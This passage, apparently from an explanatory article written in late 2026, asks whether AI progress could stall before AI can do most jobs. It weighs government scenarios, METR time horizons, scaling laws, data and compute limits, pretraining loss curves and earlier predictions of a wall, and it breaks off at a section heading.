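# Could AI progress stop before AI can do most human jobs?

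## What would it mean for AI to hit a wall before it can do most jobs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as translating a contract, writing a program or reading an X-ray. The most capable systems of 2026 grew out of large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long assignments on a computer. Several of the companies that build these systems openly aim to create AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. People disagree about whether present methods will get them there. Sceptics expect AI to hit a wall, meaning that its progress will stop or slow sharply, and stay that way, while people still do most jobs better.

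A wall could be general or partial. In a general stall, the best systems stop improving at almost everything. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft. Speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier. In a slowdown, gains keep coming but take longer. The paper's example is antibiotic discovery, which flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as researchers ran out of easy finds. Under a selective limit, AI keeps improving at some kinds of work, perhaps far beyond any human, but gets stuck at others.

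What counts as evidence depends on whether the wall is a general stall in AI progress or a failure to learn some of the skills that jobs require. A record score in mathematics is evidence against a general stall, but it doesn't show whether AI will ever be able to run a hospital ward or calm an angry customer.

### How developers train AI and how researchers measure it

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts very large amounts of text or other data piece by piece, while an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learnt) to make the next prediction slightly better. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and the procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Because each attempt needs a score, the method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, cheaply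 and reliably, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from reinforcement learning seem to carry over to other work less well than gains from pretraining.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past models, for how prediction error falls as model size, data and computing power grow. Developers have relied on these formulas to build ever larger models, and the computing power used to train a leading model has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. But the pattern might not hold for future models, and even if it does, prediction error could keep falling without models gaining any ability that an employer would notice.

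A widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled professionals on a large set of software tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the AI's results. On this curve, if a task takes a person time t, the AI's chance of completing it is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the AI's chance of success is one half. It measures task difficulty by how long people take, not how long the AI works, since an AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

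However, equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

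"Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI might do that while people still outperform it in many occupations.

### Most tasks, most jobs, most workers

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as drafting a lease. A job is a set of tasks plus the responsibility for fitting them together. If every job consisted of ten tasks and AI could do nine of the ten in each, it could do 90% of all tasks but could not do any job in full.

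METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. First, METR's test tasks are self-contained, so they show what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in eight hours, and an experienced employee who knows the project gets more done in that time. Second, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Third, most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score.

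Replacing workers takes more than the ability to do their jobs, because an employer has to want to replace them and pay for it, and the law has to permit it. Two of the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning exercise by the UK Government Office for Science, show how far replacement can lag behind ability. In both, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform. Under "Augmented Growth", legal and social considerations and scarce computing power keep people involved in most of those tasks, and many new jobs appear. Under "Transformation Economy", most firms automate many of the roles that people can perform remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new employment. Mass replacement would prove that AI could do the jobs, but AI could also have that ability while most people stayed employed.

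### What governments have planned for

Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios from a review of research, interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics, comments from an OECD expert group, and an extrapolation of past trends in time horizons to mid-2030. Their evidence stops at October 2025. They grade AI on nine scales, from language and social interaction to physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale.

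| Scenario | Trend in task length | Software task that AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Short, clearly scoped tasks, with detailed prompting and human review |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Assistant's work of hours or days; people define the task and check important decisions |
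| Progress continues | Doubling every seven months | 24 days | Many month-long professional projects on a computer, under high-level human direction |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Almost all professional work on a computer; robots still mostly behind people |

Each day in the table is 24 hours of human work, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. So "2 days" means 48 hours of work, and "24 days" means more than fourteen 40-hour weeks. The table also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of work. Under "stalls", AI can solve mathematics problems that take a person three hours, but can do only three minutes' worth of ordinary computer use.

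Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios because, they say, the evidence cannot exclude any of them. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", with low confidence, and some found a plateau plausible. The timing is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. If each came 30% faster, AI would reach the level described in "accelerates" in 2027. At 3% it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration until 2037. Nobody had measured this percentage when Hobbs and colleagues chose 10%, and they call their figure relatively arbitrary.

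All four scenarios keep AI's strengths and weaknesses in roughly their present proportions. Selective limits enter through the variants:

- Socially limited AI, a version of "slows", can analyse a written account of a quarrel. It copes badly with several people at once, with remembering them, and with keeping a steady persona.
- Forgetful AI, a version of "continues", handles long and creative assignments but tends to fail when it must durably learn something that was not in its training data. Hobbs and colleagues also mark it down for problem solving and social interaction, because both depend on memory.
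- Digital-only AI, also a version of "continues", does a month's project on a computer while its physical abilities remain at the 2025 level. An accountant's work would be exposed in that world and a plumber's would not.

Forgetful AI is the most instructive of these about jobs, because one missing ability lowers performance in several others. A limit that looks narrow on a list of skills could therefore affect many occupations.

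GO-Science combined six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and worker displacement, and also gave no likelihoods. In its most restrained scenario, "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits, and good data are scarce for many specialised work tasks. By then, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in verifiable fields, but it remains weak at new insights, open-ended tasks and retaining skills it learns after training. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation, building relationships and sensitive judgement calls. Although the slowdown is general, displacement stays within the most junior, execution-oriented roles.

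GO-Science gives "Slow Burn" its lowest capability score, but defines even that score as substantially beyond the AI of 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence only eight months older than the UK publication, yet they thought it necessary to plan for a plateau at about the 2025 level.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best models now complete software tasks that take a human expert about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives that figure for recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the old set. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. *METR's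 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to the same article.

In software, these results have overtaken the OECD's "stalls" scenario, in which AI levels off at tasks of about four and a half hours, double the 137 minutes it could manage in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues published the scenarios on 3 February 2026, and GO-Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for that same month. The working week in these results is about forty hours, roughly nine times the "stalls" plateau and close to the 48 hours that the "slows" scenario allows for mid-2030. It also exceeds the "continues" scenario, in which one doubling every seven months would have taken AI from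 137 minutes in August 2025 to about ten hours by November 2026.

The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and had warned that the old set was unreliable above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human task times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although doubling times changed by less than 10%. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 still gives about 17 hours, far above the plateau.

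According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The range was 1.3 to 3 times, so even the low end is an acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

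This rules out a stall in software that began in 2025, but not a later one. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress to 2027 followed by a plateau. Software tests also don't measure the other limits in their "stalls" scenario, in which AI cannot durably learn new skills, join smoothly in a group conversation or guide a robot through unfamiliar surroundings. METR's results on judgement fit a limit on some abilities better than a general limit, although two kinds of task are weak evidence for a lasting barrier.

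A shortage of data, computing power or money could still stop progress everywhere. The other candidates would hold AI back in particular kinds of work, or in particular parts of a job:

- AI may reach the level of an ordinary practitioner and then improve much more slowly towards that of the best people alive.
- Training may work poorly where nobody can check a result quickly, as with a business strategy or the choice of a research direction.
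- Some jobs may leave too few records for AI to learn from.
- Robots may remain too clumsy, unreliable or expensive for most physical work.
- Models may pass long tests and still fail to learn a particular workplace as a new employee does.
- A few tasks in each job may resist automation and keep a person in the post.

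## Could a shortage of data, computing power or money stop progress everywhere?

AI would stop improving at every kind of work at once only if a single cause affected them all. A shortage of data, computing power or money is the obvious candidate, because every model needs all three, whatever people use it for. If one of them ran short and nothing could replace it, AI would stop improving at tax law and chemistry in the same year.

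### What the scaling law predicts

At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that is new to it. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. A and B set the size of the errors that come from too small a model and too little text, and the exponents α and β set how fast those errors shrink as N and D grow.

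If the amount of training data (D) stops growing, B/D^β stops shrinking, and making the model larger cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^β. A shortage of computing power limits growth in both the model and the data, since training a model with N parameters takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

DeepMind's fit is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In this fit, E is 1.69, B is 410.7 and β is 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the original fitting and re-estimated the constants, which raised β to about 0.37. The table gives the error due to limited text, B/D^β, under both fits.

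| Training text | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla, 2022) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 15 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3, 2024) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 300 trillion tokens (an estimate of all usable public text) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast for any current model. The constants apply to one model design and one mixture of text, and better methods change them. But both columns show the same pattern of diminishing returns. Under the 2022 fit, halving the error takes about twelve times as much text.

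A model's ability need not improve more slowly as the reductions in its error rate get smaller. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%, although its accuracy per step is less than one percentage point higher. The first model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task and the second a 693-step task, so each tenfold cut in the error rate lets a model handle tasks about ten times longer.

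The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot go back and fix them, and neither is quite true. It also assumes that a lower loss means fewer of the mistakes that matter, rather than just better guesses at surnames and punctuation. The formula therefore can't predict whether AI will stall, only show which inputs to watch.

### Is human text running out?

In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and articles, and that developers can usefully train a model on the same text several times. The 2024 version estimated the stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected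 that if training runs kept growing, developers would use all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The early end of that range has arrived, but at least one leading developer is probably still well short of the limit. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models his company released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Under Chinchilla's rule of thumb of 20 tokens of text per parameter, 10^26 operations correspond to about 18 trillion tokens, and using up the estimated stock of 300 trillion would take some 270 times as much computing. Developers often train small models on more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run, but even five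 times as much, 90 trillion tokens, would leave most of the stock unused.

Repeating text in training adds less to the supply of data than it seems to. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text helped almost as much as new text, after which the benefit faded towards nothing. But Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so multiplying that figure by four would count repetition twice.

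### Can models learn from data that people did not write?

Models can write their own training text in any quantity, but training on it risks model collapse, in which each generation of models learns the previous one's mistakes and loses rare content. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Keeping a tenth of the original articles in the training data made the damage much smaller.

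Model collapse depends on discarding the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when each generation's new data replaces the old data and when it is added to the old data. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. With accumulation, the error grows only in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with language and image models gave consistent results. No developer has a reason to delete the human text it owns, so collapse is an argument against using synthetic data carelessly, but a weak argument that progress will stop everywhere.

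A model can avoid collapse without improving, however. Unchecked text from a model contains little information that the model did not already have. Checking can add information. If a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a program keeps only the twelve valid ones, the next model can train on twelve sound examples that may be new. Simulators provide similar checks. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on what models experience as they act in simulations and in the real world. They think it equally possible that present methods will reach their natural limits by 2030.

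### The Stanford panel and the labs' loss curves

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which an expert panel assesses the state of AI every five years, was more pessimistic about scaling in its report of 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the twelve-person panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but concluded that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase, though it also predicted that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

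Twelve days later OpenAI released evidence that the panel did not have. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which means that the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

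Most of that improvement came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the end of 2025, the pretraining losses alone would have been good grounds for concluding that pretraining had stalled, but that conclusion would have been wrong within months.

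Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and 机器之心 lists the figures. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a drop of 0.034 in almost two years. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, a drop of 0.013 in three months. That is about three times the earlier rate, although the trend is short and rests on only three models. The two companies use different test text, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't show that its models predict better than OpenAI's.

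The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, Mowshowitz reports, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. The company also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the scores may not correct for this. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would raise their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this idea on models that anyone can download and found that losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell closely together. This weakens the objection but does not settle it for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's separate measurements also make it less likely that the bend is purely an artefact.

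Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power instead of time on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in OpenAI's loss came from larger training runs, how much from better data and how much from better methods. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's explanation for Anthropic is rapid progress in algorithms, which has made total training compute a poor guide to what a model can do. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

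The panel and the labs agree more than they seem to, since both expect better algorithms to matter more than sheer size. They disagree about whether a shortage of data is already holding models back, and the loss curves are the better evidence on that question. If a shortage were holding models back, pretraining loss should have levelled off in 2026, but it fell faster than before.

### How much room is left in reinforcement learning?

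Loss measures only pretraining, but ability also depends on reinforcement learning. The table shows the large gap between loss and ability by listing pretraining losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
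| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4o answers at once, while o3 works through a problem at length before it replies. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. Pretraining still matters, since GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by 10 points without o3's training in reasoning. The scores are rough because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

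So progress could continue through a stall in pretraining, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would remain. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the leading companies' models. It also comes from a period when developers were expanding reinforcement learning very quickly, which they cannot do forever.

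Suppose pretraining a model uses 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, and a second tenfold increase raises it to 200. Reinforcement learning has then grown a hundredfold, while the total has not quite doubled. A third tenfold increase would raise the total to 1,100. Once the two stages use about the same amount of computing, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The computing used in training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

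A commenter in the 2025 discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought that developers had nearly reached that point with xAI's Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. If so, the recent acceleration would soon end, having brought the older trend forward by less than a year. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* is more hopeful. It reports that reinforcement learning kept improving with more computing power during o3's development, just as pretraining had, though this doesn't show who can afford the next tenfold increase.

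Progress was still faster than the old trend in October 2026, when METR estimated the twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Opinions differ on its cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold speedup, in 2024 and late 2025 respectively. On this reading, Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, and there is no reason to expect a second doubling from the same source. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes more of the acceleration to AI systems that now do part of the research, which could keep speeding up progress.

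One test suggests that the gains are narrower than they appear from the headline indices. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models and found one on three of its four measures. The exception was an index built from unusual machine-learning problems, on which models get five attempts each and no outside tools. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at work of that kind. Because reinforcement learning suits tasks with verifiable results, it is more likely to sustain progress in programming than across all kinds of work.

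METR estimates that OpenAI's loss is now falling four to ten times faster than before but found no matching acceleration in ability scores, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Developers may still be learning to use the better pretrained models, or each further drop in loss may now improve ability less, which would favour the sceptics. Another year of data should help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI expects new transformative abilities to appear as loss enters the range from 0.70 to 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November.

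### Chips, power and finance

The physical limits on a single training run are still some way off. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* how large a run each constraint would allow at the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest constraint, at about 2 × 10^29 operations. The supply of chips would allow about 9 × 10^29, and data, including images and video, about 2 × 10^30. All three estimates have wide ranges, but the central estimate for electricity is 2,000 times the 10^26 operations that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below.

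But final training runs are only one use of chips. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, by 机器之心's account, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Running finished models for customers also uses computing power, so a company can be short of chips even when its largest training run looks modest. Davidson considers whether AI systems may supply endless ideas but lack enough computing power to test them. He thinks that a doubling of research speed without this bottleneck rules out the strongest forms of the argument, though the bottleneck could still come later. Some improvements may also appear only in very large models, and researchers would never find them if they could no longer build larger ones.

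Supplies of electricity and land are harder to expand quickly than software. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. A one-gigawatt campus, the size that AI companies planned to complete in 2026, would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year at full power. The AI100 panel warns that the building boom is straining supplies of energy and fresh water, and Constantin reports that US voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Local refusals can delay construction and raise its cost, but they could stop progress everywhere only if they spread to most of the places where companies could build.

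Money could run out sooner. Investment in data centres and chips has passed that of earlier booms, the panel found, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. Yet the panel found no sign of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Radar Digital carries a report that OpenAI's revenue is stagnant and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash. Spending on this scale depends on investors who expect much larger revenues later. If they stopped expecting those revenues, the money could disappear within months, even if the scaling laws still held.

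Companies might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports. A six-week delay would not stop progress, and Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss alone would at most halve its speed.

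### What would happen if investors pulled out?

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to ten. The same factors can be used to estimate the effect of a financial crash. In the lower rows of the table, algorithms take two years instead of one to improve threefold, because researchers would also lose jobs and experiments in a crash.

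| Spending on hardware | Algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | 11-fold a year | 11 months |
| Stays flat | Threefold a year | 4.5-fold a year | 18 months |
| Stays flat | Threefold in two years | 2.6-fold a year | 2.4 years |
| Halves every year | Threefold in two years | 1.3-fold a year | 8.8 years |

Flat spending would slow progress without stopping it. Progress nearly stalls everywhere only in the last row, where spending falls to an eighth of its former level within three years and research also suffers. Even that stall would last only if spending stayed low, and if the collapse ended after two years, it would seem by 2035 to have only delayed progress.

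The calculation assumes that chips keep improving even when fewer people buy them, which is doubtful over several years. It also leaves out a sudden loss of supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a war or blockade there could cut deliveries faster than any loss of confidence among investors.

A crash would not take away existing AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, even if growth in investment slows. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices might rise at first, because competition for customers has helped push them down and struggling companies would stop selling cheaply. But after a few years, far more employers could afford whatever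 the best models of 2026 can do, including work that is now too expensive to automate, and people would keep only the jobs that those models could not do.

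## Have earlier predictions of a wall come true?

Since at least 2022, critics and some insiders have warned that AI was about to stop improving, but progress has not stalled overall. Their claims differed, though, and some were right.

### Marcus in 2022 and Newman in 2023

The idea's slogan comes from *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 Nautilus article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind today's language models. Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observations, which might stop holding, and that developers might already be close to diminishing returns. He said that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 is given a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, and it writes that the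 person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of ordinary software.

The slogan quickly failed as a forecast of what AI would be able to do. Wildeford recounts in *GPT-5* that GPT-4 scored very well on a bar exam a year later, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 then did much better on expert-level questions in mathematics, science and programming. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. That narrower claim is still open, and it is hard to test because developers have combined scaling with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and the ability to run programs.

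His complaint about reliability has held up better. He thought deep learning suited work in which mistakes matter little, such as tagging photographs, but not work in which one error can kill someone. Models still fail unpredictably at the edge of their ability. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks at its 50% time horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

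In 2023 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote that he thought of AGI as "decades" away. He argued in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers had to get self-driving cars to stay in their lane before they could find out how the cars behaved around fire hoses, or when pranksters put a traffic cone on the bonnet. Newman thought the tasks AI had succeeded at by then were all ones that a new employee could do in the first five minutes on the job, without any background. He also thought a qualified person could do each part of these tasks in a few minutes, without going back to revise.

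Three years is too short to judge a forecast of decades, but the second of those limits no longer holds. Models now work for hours on a program, testing and correcting it. The need for background knowledge remains, and METR cites it as one reason why long time horizons don't mean that a model can do a job. Newman was also responding to Dario Amodei, who had recently speculated that human-level AI "could happen in two or three years", but at the end of 2026 people still do most jobs better than AI.

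### The disappointing training runs of 2024

The reports of November 2024 came from inside the industry. OpenAI employees told The Information, a technology news site, that Orion, the company's next large model, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at programming. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who quoted both reports in The Obsolete Newsletter, noted that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its competitors, which gave him a reason to argue that size no longer mattered.

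These reports were largely right about pretraining, as OpenAI's loss curve later confirmed. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Lovely saw at the time that a plateau in pretraining didn't mean a wall for deep learning as a whole, because the reasoning model o1 offered another way to improve. He still expected progress to slow. Wiblin reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead became two to three times faster from September 2024.

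The plateau may also have been partly due to companies choosing to delay larger pretraining runs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If reinforcement learning improved models more per dollar, companies had good reason to wait. Anthropic then trained Mythos, which is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as its predecessors. By Wiblin's reading of the company's index, Mythos brought six months of progress in three months, and progress then returned to its old rate for at least two months. It therefore seems more likely that companies had put off larger pretraining runs than that such runs had stopped working.

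### GPT-5 and the reversal that followed

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the public saw it as a flop, although it was on the existing trend. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that heavy spending on reinforcement learning would bring time horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. But he expected progress to continue, with time horizons doubling about every 170 days, slightly faster than the historical average, and reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

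That was too slow. At one doubling every 170 days, GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes would have grown to about 15 hours by November 2026, when the best models reached about 40 hours on METR's revised tests. Greenblatt had already raised the same probability to just under 30% that spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around twenty times as long. But he still found that AI had poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that these were improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out assignments.

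Other observers changed their minds even faster. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he compared the change in his profession to an earthquake. Wiblin points out that the industry had spent that autumn debating what agents supposedly lacked, such as continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training). As far as he could tell, developers solved none of those problems before agents became useful. Instead, more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made mistakes at each step rare enough for agents to be useful. The sceptics had identified a real weakness, but they were wrong that programmers would have no use for agents until someone fixed it.

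### Forecasts that were too fast

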